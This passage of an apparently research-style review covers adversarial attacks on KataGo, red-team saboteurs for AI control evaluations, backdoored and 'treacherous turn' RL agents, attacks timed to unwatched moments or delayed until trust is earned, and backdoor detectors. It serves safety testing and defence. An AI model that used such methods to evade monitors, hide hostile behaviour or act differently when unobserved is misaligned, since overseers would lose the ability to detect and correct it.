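The humanoids were poor athletes by human standards, so a better victim might not have had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. In Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he says he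 wanted a handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

KataGo combines a neural network with tree search. The network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by self-play, training on both players' moves. In what they call victim-play, Wang and colleagues replaced one side with a frozen copy of KataGo and trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

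The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is itself. Doing the same against KataGo would predict the adversary's moves instead of KataGo's. So whenever the search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it takes the move from KataGo's network. The simpler version leaves out KataGo's own search. A more exact version simulates that search in full each time, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. The simpler version was usually enough, and giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move didn't help.

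An untrained adversary loses every game against a superhuman opponent, which gives RL almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights, partly because they assumed no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage exploration. They then trained it on a curriculum that began with an early version of KataGo, saved partway through its training. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version, and after reaching the final version they gave it more and more search. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other outcomes, such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary learned something even from lost games. A red team whose saboteur is always caught on the first day has the same problem, and could likewise start by training it against weaker safeguards.

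The first adversary trained this way used 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. This looks more like a technicality than a weakness at Go, so Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing couldn't change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

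They then trained a second adversary against the version with the new rule. This adversary steers KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate collapses just before the capture, often with only one move to go. At 4,096 visits per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but that was still equivalent to 2,223 days, or about six years, on one graphics processor. Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile tried a similar method on a copy of AlphaZero, a predecessor of MuZero.

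The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human amateur, but the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this circular pattern, because an adversary that was simply better at Go than KataGo would have revealed no particular weakness.

Red teams can't hire a human supervisor for millions of training runs, so they may train the saboteur against a learned stand-in. The saboteur could then find the equivalent of the ring, an attack that defeats the stand-in but that a person would stop immediately. The harm figure would then be too high for the real warehouse. It could also be too low if the person has blind spots that the stand-in lacks.

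### Three defences

People can learn to avoid the ring attack in a few minutes, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a superhuman Go program could too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching it and trained a new adversary against each finished defence.

KataGo's developers built the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The resulting networks never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended KataGo, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that the defence had used. The new attack was a slight variant of the old one. A different adversary learned a new attack, called the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away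 two stones for no reason and then cannot make the recapture it needs because of a rule against repeating positions.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against that victim, for nine rounds. The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they built up a representation of the board from small local patches, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. The team trained a Go program from scratch on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players.

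Adversaries beat all three defences. The table gives the main results, with KataGo's original network for comparison. Most come from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, in which the research institute FAR.AI describes the defence experiments.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
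| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, trained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
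| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made adversaries win less often against victims that searched deeply, and adversaries needed more compute to reach those lower win rates. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that doesn't adapt takes little compute. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. But what the victims learned from one variant of the ring attack hardly carried over to the next. The variants differ in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, and a human player would find them all about equally easy to stop.

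The fresh adversary had never played any of the intermediate victims, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the final victim, yet it won 81% of games against that victim at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits its win rate stuck at 4%, and a second fresh adversary, trained from a different starting point, also failed at high visits. The last adversary of the arms race beat the same victim in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, sixteen times as much search. An evaluator with only the two fresh adversaries would therefore have wrongly concluded that the victim was nearly safe once it searched enough.

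Similarly, the victims from rounds five, six and eight lost fairly few games to the adversaries trained against them, and looked more robust than the others. But the round-nine adversary beat every victim, including those three, even when the victims searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three victims were no more robust than the final one, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change would improve although much better ones existed.

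They could tell because they had a stronger adversary to try. A red team that trains one saboteur per set of safeguards lacks this check. The obvious precaution is to run every saboteur against every version of the safeguards, including versions it never trained on. This takes very little compute compared with training and would have exposed all three false results in the arms race.

The networks in these experiments are no longer current. According to KataGo's training site, the project switched its self-play to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. There seems to be no published attack on the new networks yet. The switch by itself is not much reason to expect safety, since Tseng and colleagues' own transformer lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. But the new networks are much stronger, and someone would have to train an adversary against them to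 find out whether they are vulnerable.

### Fitting the attacker to the victim

Some victims may look robust because their attackers are poor, and the reward may be one reason an attacker is poor. Gleave and colleagues rewarded only wins. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write more detailed rewards. In each round, the model proposed four reward functions, an attacker trained briefly on each, and the model picked the best and used the results to write new ones. Four rounds were enough. For the humanoid sumo game, the final reward included terms for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, with more weight on aggression as the attacker's win rate rose.

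In three of the humanoid games and three driving tasks, attackers with these rewards had success rates 19 to 29 percentage points higher than attackers with a plain win-or-lose reward. The rate rose from 51% to 80% in You Shall Not Pass and from 37% to 60% in sumo. Jiang and colleagues then trained the attackers further, with extra reward tied to the moments when a bad move would hurt the victim most. This added another 3 to 7 points, and it helped the attackers with the win-or-lose reward by a similar amount.

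These comparisons probably overstate the new method's advantage somewhat. The 51% is supposed to represent the approach of Gleave and colleagues, but they got 86% in the same game with a plain reward, slightly above the 85% that Jiang and colleagues reached with their full method. Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five training runs after a search over 100 combinations of settings, which may account for much of the gap, and the two studies may not have used identical victims. Still, nominally the same attack on the same game produced 51% in one study and 86% in the other, so a control evaluation that reported a single number could be off by as much.

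*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on attackers' training settings. Its attackers use the PA-AD method to disturb the victim's observations. The study trained six defended victims and tested each against the same 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 for each victim, overlapped little between victims, so the settings that worked best against one defence were usually not the best against another. The paper notes that earlier studies tried fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216, and often didn't report which settings they had searched.

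Suppose a red team carefully tunes its saboteur's training recipe against an old monitor, then reruns the same recipe against a new one. Harm may drop because the new monitor is better, or because the recipe was tuned for the old one. A fair comparison of safeguards uses the best saboteur for each after a similar amount of tuning.

Versions of a single system can also differ in this way. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did badly against later versions, and that one that beat the final version did badly against the early one. If the warehouse updates its monitor every month, a saboteur trained against last month's monitor is a useful starting point for further training but can't serve as a test of the current monitor.

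### How much the attacker knows about the victim

Researchers distinguish three levels of access to the victim. With black-box access, which Gleave and colleagues used, the attacker can play against the victim and observe what it does. With grey-box access, the attacker can also run the victim's network on any input but can't read the weights. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues needed grey-box access because their adversary's search runs KataGo's network before every move. White-box access also includes the weights and the network's internal activity. Researchers use these labels loosely. For example, Jiang and colleagues call their attack black-box, but their attacker also receives the victim's observations, which a real opponent would often lack.

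Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much white-box access helps an adversary. In a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven, they trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of adversary against every victim. The first kind observed only the game. The others also received information from the victim: the second its action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, the third the activity in the last layer of its network, and the fourth all of these. Because the game is close to zero-sum, an adversary can reverse the sign of the victim's estimate to get a rough estimate of its own prospects.

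All three kinds of white-box adversary learned faster than the black-box one and ended up stronger. The two that saw the victim network's activity performed as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box adversary after 50 million. A tenfold reduction in training steps would matter a great deal at the scale of the KataGo attacks. However, the football victims had trained for no longer than their attackers, and nobody knows whether the reduction would be as large against a victim as strong as KataGo.

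Casper and colleagues argue that this kind of access favours the defender, since developers can always look inside their own system and outside attackers usually can't. The argument seems even stronger for a control evaluation, where the owner of the safeguards is on the same side as the red team and can share everything with it.

But an attack policy that reads a monitor's internal activity while it runs has information that the real robot would lack, so it can cause more harm than the worst case H*, which covers only policies with the robot's own observations. Overstating the risk in this way is safer than understating it, but it could lead an owner to reject adequate safeguards. A red team can avoid most of this error by using the internal information only during training, for example as an input to the value network, which it discards afterwards. The finished saboteur then acts only on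 what the robot can observe.

Deciding how little access a scheming agent would have is harder. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary, without further training, on two other strong Go programs. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, while its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without access to any network, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, and also beat Leela Zero. An algorithm had found the attack earlier by training against a copy of KataGo, and the attack was simple enough for a person to learn. An agent that can't query the warehouse's monitor might still do well against it if the monitor is a lightly modified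 version of a model that anyone can download.

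## What does a backdoored agent show that a trained saboteur does not?

Suppose the warehouse inspects a new robot's parcels after every 100 deliveries, but only after every 1,000 once the robot has made 10,000 clean deliveries. A saboteur that breaks everything from its first day can ruin at most 100 parcels before an inspection exposes it. A robot that delivers parcels intact until it has made 10,000 deliveries can then ruin up to 1,000. It can do more damage without being any better at breaking things, because its clean record has earned it less frequent inspections.

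In principle, RL could teach a saboteur to wait, since 1,000 is more than 100. But waiting through 10,000 deliveries of 20 steps each takes 200,000 steps, and even with γ = 0.9999, harm that far away is discounted to about two billionths of its value. The usual way to get an attacker with a clean record is therefore to build a backdoored agent.

### Two policies and a switch

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives a short definition for games. A backdoored policy is

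π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, and π_win(s) otherwise,

where π_win plays to win and π_fail plays to lose. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, adapt this to agents that have a task reward and a separate safety cost, with a limit κ on the total cost. Without the trigger, their ideal backdoored agent follows the best policy that stays within the limit. With it, the agent follows the policy that earns the most reward while exceeding the limit.

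A backdoor counts as effective if the cost with the trigger is above the limit κ and above the cost without the trigger. It counts as stealthy if the cost without the trigger stays within κ and the reward with the trigger is no lower than usual. Suppose the limit is two collisions a week. The robot normally delivers 1,000 parcels a week with one collision. With the trigger, it delivers 1,050 with nine collisions because it cuts across the walkway. This backdoor meets both conditions, and a manager who counted only deliveries would see an improvement.

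A simple way to build an attacker that meets the definition is to run the deployed agent's own network until the trigger appears and then hand control to a saboteur. Without the trigger, the attacker behaves exactly like the deployed agent, and nobody has to train one network to do both jobs. Researchers usually do train a single network, because they are studying a different threat, a supplier who sells or publishes a model with a hidden flaw. A red team that only measures behaviour doesn't need a single network, but it does need a saboteur that can take over in the middle of a delivery, so it should train the saboteur from situations that the normal agent gets into.

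### How TrojAI changed the environment

Much of the work on backdoored RL agents comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 and focused mainly on finding backdoors in image and language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also describes how the programme's evaluation team planted backdoors in RL agents.

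They start from a partially observed decision process, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). The states S, actions A, transition rule P, reward R and discount γ work as in the warehouse example. Ω is the set of observations the agent could receive, and O gives the probability of each one. To plant a backdoor, they build an augmented copy,

(S̄, A, P̄, R̄, Ω̄, Ō, γ),

in which everything with a bar may differ from the original. Ω̄ contains all the normal observations and may contain extra ones that serve as triggers. The reward R̄ matters most, and Reese and colleagues found that changing it alone was often enough.

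The agent trains in normal and triggered copies of the environment side by side. It learns two behaviours because the two kinds of copy reward different ones, provided that its observations reveal which kind it is in. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) treats this as ordinary training on two tasks at once. Ashcraft and Karra typically ran eight normal copies and two triggered ones, and found that the balance between them was often critical for efficient learning.

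Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, had their first success with the Atari game Boxing. They gave the agent numbers from the game's memory, such as the players' positions and scores. The trigger shifted all these numbers by a fixed amount, and they multiplied the reward by −1 whenever the trigger was present. After about 21.5 million frames of training, the agent averaged 52.22 over 100 normal games and −62.69 over 100 triggered ones, so it had learned to lose heavily, not just to play badly.

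### LavaWorld

LavaWorld is a small grid that the agent crosses from the top-left corner to a green goal square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with one gap lies across the way, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, as numbers for the type and colour of each square. If it reaches the goal at step t of at most T, it earns

1 − 0.9 · t/T,

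and everything else earns 0. With T = 100, arriving at step 20 earns 0.82 and arriving at step 60 earns 0.46.

The trigger multiplies the numbers in the observation by a constant or adds a constant to them. When it is present, the rewards for the goal and lava are swapped, so walking into lava earns a positive reward and reaching the goal earns nothing. The grid and the rules of movement stay the same, so the agent can find lava with the skills it uses to avoid it.

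*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoored agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of normal episodes, compared with 98% for agents without a backdoor, and walked into lava in 98% of triggered episodes. Testing without the trigger would not have distinguished the two kinds of agent. However, these figures cover only agents selected because they had learned both behaviours, and many others had not.

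A weakness of LavaWorld as a stand-in for a scheming robot is that someone has to alter the sensor's readings before they reach the network to set off the backdoor. A robot with its own hostile aim would react to something it noticed in the warehouse.

### Triggers that occur naturally

Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger in-distribution if the normal environment can produce it by itself. In the warehouse, a pallet with a cone on either side would be an example. Nobody has to tamper with the camera, and the pattern looks ordinary.

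Randomized LavaWorld has ten lava squares in random places instead of a line. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares. Once the agent has seen it, only the lava in the cross gives a reward until the end of the episode. The trigger has to be rare, or the agent would keep failing in normal use. A rough count suggests that the cross would appear by chance in one to four of every 10,000 layouts. Even a very long ordinary test might therefore include only one or two failures, which would be easy to dismiss as accidents.

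The selected agents succeeded in 100% of normal episodes and 93% of triggered ones. The 93% is probably slightly too high, because the scoring counts a triggered episode as correct if the agent reaches the goal without seeing the cross. This is most likely why agents with no backdoor scored 23% to 25% on the triggered test.

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with a ball or a key, goes down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the far end. The wall squares have random colours, and the trigger is a particular pattern of them, after which the agent should choose the wrong object. It can't see the pattern when it reaches either object, so it has to remember it. Reese and colleagues concede that the task is a weak test of memory, since the agent needs to update its memory only once.

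A larger trigger pattern makes the backdoor less likely to go off by accident. With six colours, nine wall squares at the end of the corridor allow about 10 million patterns. Three squares in the starting room allow only 216, so that trigger would appear by chance about 46 times in 10,000 episodes. The agents also misfired on patterns that resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced this by adding training episodes in which a few of the trigger's squares had the wrong colour and the normal reward applied. The 24 backdoored agents they selected then made no mistakes with or without the trigger.

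In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated three-wheeled car uses lidar to sense directions and distances. Its normal task is to drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while teal cubes move around. The backdoor trigger is two cubes that keep fixed positions relative to the car, such as one on each side. When the trigger is present, the reward changes to favor driving to the red circle. Across all 40 backdoored cars, the average success rate was 98% in both normal and triggered episodes. Cars without the backdoor went to the red circle only 3% to 4% of the time when the cubes were beside them, so the cubes weren't simply pushing the cars there.

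Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how often planting a backdoor worked across a wider range of triggers and settings. An agent passed if it succeeded in at least 95% of episodes.

| Environment | What set off the backdoor | Passed the normal task | Passed the triggered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Altered observations | 419 of 450 (93.1%) | 242 of 450 (53.8%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Pattern of lava squares | 622 of 741 (83.9%) | 99 of 741 (13.4%) |
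| Colorful Memory | Colours of walls | 310 of 360 (86.1%) | 242 of 360 (67.2%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Positions of two cubes | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

All 496 agents trained on Randomized LavaWorld without a backdoor passed the normal task, so planting a backdoor also made that task harder to learn. In Colorful Memory, the backdoored agents passed the normal task more often. Only half of the agents without a backdoor passed, perhaps because they got less training.

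For a control evaluation, failed attempts to implant a backdoor matter more than successful ones. An agent whose backdoor failed will do no harm under any safeguards, and a careless red team could credit the safeguards for that. The red team can check for this by showing the agent its trigger with the safeguards switched off and confirming that it attacks.

Reese and colleagues report few positive results from the programme's work with teams of agents. In one, Ashcraft and Karra trained one of four "pursuers", which have to surround a fleeing target together, to get within one step of surrounding it and then not finish, by rewarding the near miss and penalising the capture. This sabotage is interesting because a pursuer that keeps almost succeeding looks unlucky.

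### The treacherous turn that didn't happen

Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) also tried to get an agent to turn on its supervisor without planting a backdoor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI cooperating while it is weak and then pursuing its own aims once nobody can stop it. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong described a toy version based on a Zelda video game, and Michaël Trazzi later programmed it. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* builds on Trazzi's program.

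The agent, Link, is rewarded for collecting hearts. A shopkeeper gives him one for each rupee (a coin) that he puts in a pot. There is also a machine that makes hearts, and Link could use it himself if the shopkeeper weren't there to punish him. He has a bow for breaking the ice around the rupees, but he can also shoot the shopkeeper with it. In the first 100 steps of an episode, a shot at the shopkeeper works half the time, and a miss brings a penalty equivalent to 10 hearts. The penalty for using the machine while the shopkeeper is active is 100. After 100 steps Link gets the bow of light, which never misses, so in the remaining 100 steps he can shoot the shopkeeper safely and take hearts from the machine without being punished.

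Trazzi had trained an agent with tabular Q-learning, an old RL method that stores a value for every action in every situation. That agent did make the turn, collecting rupees for 100 steps before it shot the shopkeeper and used the machine. But it had memorised one sequence of actions for one fixed layout and failed completely if Link started on a different square.

Ashcraft and colleagues wanted a neural network that could do this in layouts it hadn't memorised. In their first attempts, agents struggled to find this solution or any other, so they randomised the positions of Link, the rupee, the ice, the pot and the hearts. They also adjusted the reward so that, once Link had the bow of light, turning on the shopkeeper always earned more reward than collecting rupees. Then they trained agents with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Even the rupee task was hard for agents to learn. Those that learned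 it stopped exploring and collected rupees for the whole episode, and no version of the training produced an agent that turned on the shopkeeper.

Deliberately training in the turn was easy by comparison. They used the bow of light as a trigger and trained the agent in eight copies of the environment. In four, Link never had the bow and earned reward only for collecting rupees. In the other four, he had it from the start and earned reward only for removing the shopkeeper and using the machine. A second version allowed only starting positions from which using the machine earned more reward. They also wrote a script that made the turn and trained a network to imitate it.

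The table gives success rates over 100 episodes. Success means that Link never shot at the shopkeeper without the bow of light and did shoot at him with it. The last two columns cover episodes in which Link received the bow partway through.

| How the agent learned | Never had the bow of light | Had it throughout | Received it partway | Total reward, partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor training | 100% | 100% | 88% | 15.47 |
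| Backdoor training, limited starting positions | 100% | 97% | 75% | 20.44 |
| Imitation of the script | 100% | 98% | 89% | 23.85 |
| The script itself | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.91 |

All three trained agents did worst in the partway episodes, which are the ones that resemble a treacherous turn. The two trained by RL had never practised switching between normal and harmful behaviour within an episode. This same handover problem would affect any red team that trains the two behaviours only in separate episodes.

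The attackers also differed in skill, but the success rates measure only whether Link shot at the shopkeeper, not how well he exploited it afterwards. The hand-written script was the strongest attacker in the study. The imitator collected 82% as much reward as the script, and the agent with the plain backdoor collected 54%.

### What the failed turn is evidence for

RL agents might turn on their supervisors even if no one plants the behaviour. PPO could discover the turn only by happening to try a sequence of actions that its earlier training discouraged. Link had to shoot the shopkeeper and then use the machine, after learning that both usually brought large penalties. A saboteur that never happens to block the fire exit fails to learn for much the same reason. An agent that could work out the consequences in advance wouldn't need to find such a sequence by chance.

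The Q-learning result doesn't prove the opposite either, because that agent had made the turn many times in training and was rewarded for it. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI gets one real opportunity and has to recognise it without practice.

The study's second environment, the Absent Supervisor, shows that planted and natural behaviour can be hard to tell apart. The agent walks to a goal and can take a shortcut over a forbidden square. A supervisor, if present, punishes the shortcut, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. With the supervisor present in a random half of the episodes, the trained agents took the long way when watched and the shortcut when not, with 100% accuracy. Ashcraft and colleagues count this as a planted backdoor, with the supervisor as the trigger. But the environment's ordinary rules already favour the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent, so an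 engineer who trained a robot under intermittent supervision could produce the same behaviour by accident.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) supports this worry. In its experiments, RL strengthened a language model's tendency to behave differently depending on oversight. The researchers planted no backdoor, gave no demonstrations, and never told the model that it was in training or how to act when overseen. They also found almost no sign, before or after RL, that the model recognised it was being tested. The result may not carry over to small RL agents like Link, which started with none of a language model's extensive knowledge about supervisors and being caught. Still, TrojAI's failure to get a natural turn in a tiny grid looks like weak evidence that such behaviour is rare.

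*Training Natural Schemers* also describes a trade-off between how reliably a test model shows the behaviour and how plausibly that behaviour could arise in real training. TrojAI's backdoored agents are very reliable but not very plausible. Low plausibility is acceptable in a control evaluation, which assumes a hostile agent anyway.

### Changing the aim or forcing an action

Backdoors differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes policy-level backdoors, which change the agent's long-term goal, from action-level backdoors, which make it output one particular action. A policy-level backdoor might make a warehouse robot start looking for ways to block the fire exit, while an action-level backdoor might make it open its gripper whenever the trigger appears.

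An early policy-level example is *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), in which an agent with memory crosses a grid full of holes. The user wants it to go to one corner and the attacker wants it to go to another. PNAct's agents are also policy-level, since they continue the task without regard for safety. *UNIDOOR* (2025) includes action-level examples, in which a simulated lunar lander fires its main engine or a cart pushes to the right. The boundary between the two levels isn't sharp. Dai and colleagues class Ashcraft and Karra's work as action-level, though an agent that walks several squares to reach a particular patch of lava seems to be pursuing an aim.

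Success rates for forced actions are a poor guide to harm. Dai and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's output at one triggered step is close enough to the chosen action. By this measure, extreme actions were much easier to plant than moderate ones. In a simulated walker, the success rate was 99% to 100% for actions at the limits of the range and 11% for one in the middle. But the harm an action does depends on when the agent takes it. A robot that opens its gripper and drops a load could kill someone standing below, but would do no harm over an empty floor. With an action-level backdoor, whoever controls the trigger picks the moment and so does most of the planning. A scheming robot would have to do that planning itself, so policy-level backdoors are a better stand-in for it.

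Dai and colleagues also found an exception to TrojAI's rule that a backdoor depends mainly on the changed reward. They studied agents that learn by copying recorded sequences of actions instead of maximising a reward. Changing the recorded rewards made almost no difference to whether these agents learned the backdoor, so the red team has to alter the examples they copy.

### A trigger compared with a schemer's judgement

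The comparison between backdoors and scheming is fairly common in alignment research. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses it to draw lessons from theorems about backdoors, and warns that the lessons are limited by the strength of the analogy. In a talk on this work under the same title, Hilton (2024) describes the worry as an AI that pays attention to whether it is in training, in which case "I am no longer in training" would be the trigger.

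The important difference between a backdoored agent and a scheming one is who chooses when to attack. The builder of a backdoored agent fixes the trigger in advance, and the agent attacks when the trigger appears, even if the moment is bad. A scheming agent would judge for itself when an attack was worth the risk.

This can make the harm figure far too low. Suppose a warehouse camera is out of order 10% of the time, and the trigger is a pattern of floor markings unrelated to the camera. About 90% of the attacks will then happen while the camera is working, and the evaluators may conclude that it stops nearly all sabotage. A scheming robot that could tell when the camera was off would attack only then, and the camera would catch none of its attacks.

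The red team can fix this problem by making the camera's status light the trigger, much as the Absent Supervisor uses the supervisor. The backdoored robot then attacks when a schemer probably would. But the red team can plant only the conditions it has thought of, and a schemer might also wait for a more valuable load, or give up for the week after noticing that the night guard has started doing extra rounds. If the red team instead uses RL to train the attacker with the monitor present, the attacker can learn when to attack, though only by trial and error.

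A big advantage of a known trigger is that evaluators can set off the attack as often as they like and measure the response each time, which would be impossible with a real schemer. The trigger also makes backdoored agents convenient for testing detectors, though that convenience may be misleading.

### Attacks that wait for a number

Researchers would need a backdoor with no visible trigger to study AISI's open question about misbehaviour that starts only after k steps or k units of reward. AISI knows of no earlier work on this question.

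Some existing backdoor triggers are similar to waiting for k steps. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separates instant triggers, which fit into one observation, from sequential triggers, which are spread over several steps. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) planted a sequential trigger in an agent that schedules cloud computing jobs. The agent misbehaved after a series of observations met certain conditions, and the attacker could set how long the misbehaviour lasted. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. That agent was still recognising a pattern in its observations, whereas an agent that waits for k steps has to keep count even if every observation is the same.

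The red team needs only a counter and a few lines of code to write such a policy. The policy runs the normal agent until the number of steps or the total reward reaches a threshold k, and runs the saboteur from then on.

Training a single network to do it is harder, and the difficulty depends on what the network can observe. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) points out that if the state records whether the trigger is active, the policy needs no other access to the past. If the robot receives n as an input, the problem is about the same as in LavaWorld, with "n is at least k" as the trigger. The red team can start training episodes with n just below k so that the agent doesn't have to run through the whole wait. Without that input, the network has to count in its own memory. In Colorful Memory, the training signal reached back only six steps, while the warehouse robot takes about three million actions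 a week. A network trained to tell early from late would probably rely on something that changes with age, such as a battery that holds less charge, which would again be a natural trigger.

Counting reward is closer to the idea of earning trust. A delivery in 20 steps earns the robot 0.8, so reaching k = 8,000 takes 10,000 such deliveries. A collision subtracts 5, which delays the attack by about six deliveries, and a robot that stands idle never reaches k. However, robots usually receive no reward signal once deployed, so the agent would have to estimate its own total.

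No fixed trial period can catch an attacker of this kind, because the builder can always choose a larger k. This needs no experiment, but an experiment is useful when the safeguards change with the robot's record. With the inspection schedule described earlier, an attack that starts after 9,000 deliveries can ruin at most 100 parcels before the next inspection, and one that starts just after 10,000 can ruin up to 1,000. The warehouse could run the same saboteur with several values of k to find out how many more parcels a hostile robot could ruin each time the warehouse relaxes its inspections.

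## Do planted backdoors make detectors look better than they are?

The warehouse's operators want to catch a hostile robot before it breaks any parcels. A detector is a program that tries to do this by giving each agent, or each of its actions, a suspicion score. Backdoored agents are a natural choice for testing detectors because their builders know which agents are bad and what triggers them. Detectors have done very well in these tests, but they may not do as well on an agent that turned hostile without a planted backdoor.

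Planted backdoors can make detectors look better than they are. Suppose a red team backdoors 100 robots and trains them for twice as long as 100 clean ones, because two behaviours take longer to learn than one. A detector that picked up only signs of longer training would separate the two groups perfectly, but it would miss every scheming robot that had trained for the usual time. Planting could leave many other traces in a network, and a detector that has learned those traces may be useless for finding hostility.

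### What the TrojAI detectors scored

TrojAI tested detectors in competition rounds. Each team built a detector using agents labelled clean or backdoored, and the evaluators then ran it on agents the team had no access to.

Reese and colleagues give the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of backdoored agents flagged against the share of clean agents wrongly flagged, across all alarm thresholds.

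| Environment | Date of round | Agents | Detectors | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | August 2023 | 296 | 19, from 5 teams | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | September 2024 | 48 | 17, from 5 teams | 0.947 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | October 2024 | 80 | 8, from 4 teams | 0.950 |

An AUC of 0.989 means that a detector ranks about one pair in 90 in the wrong order. The averages cover only detectors that met a minimum standard. They also include several versions of the same team's work, and two teams supplied 14 of the 17 detectors for Colorful Memory.

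The error rates are less impressive than the AUCs. In the Safety Gymnasium round, the detectors correctly classified 92% of the cars that did badly on the triggered task and 87% of those that did well. Nearly all the backdoored cars do well on that task and clean cars don't, so the detectors wrongly flagged roughly 8% of clean cars and missed roughly 13% of backdoored ones. The same calculation for Colorful Memory gives about 11% and 15%. In that round, 12 of the 17 detectors missed the same backdoored agent.

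Detectors also did worse on agents that performed their ordinary task well. They correctly classified 84% of the cars that succeeded in at least 98.5% of normal episodes, and 94% of the others. Reese and colleagues warn that they couldn't control such performance measures, so the cause is uncertain. The difference still matters because a scheming agent would have to perform its ordinary task well to stay in use.

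Some improvements in score had little to do with better detection. Early rounds ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. One team got the best cross-entropy in a round with a detector that output only two scores, 0 and 0.92. Its AUC was 0.958, while another of the team's entries reached 0.992. The programme later switched to ranking by AUC.

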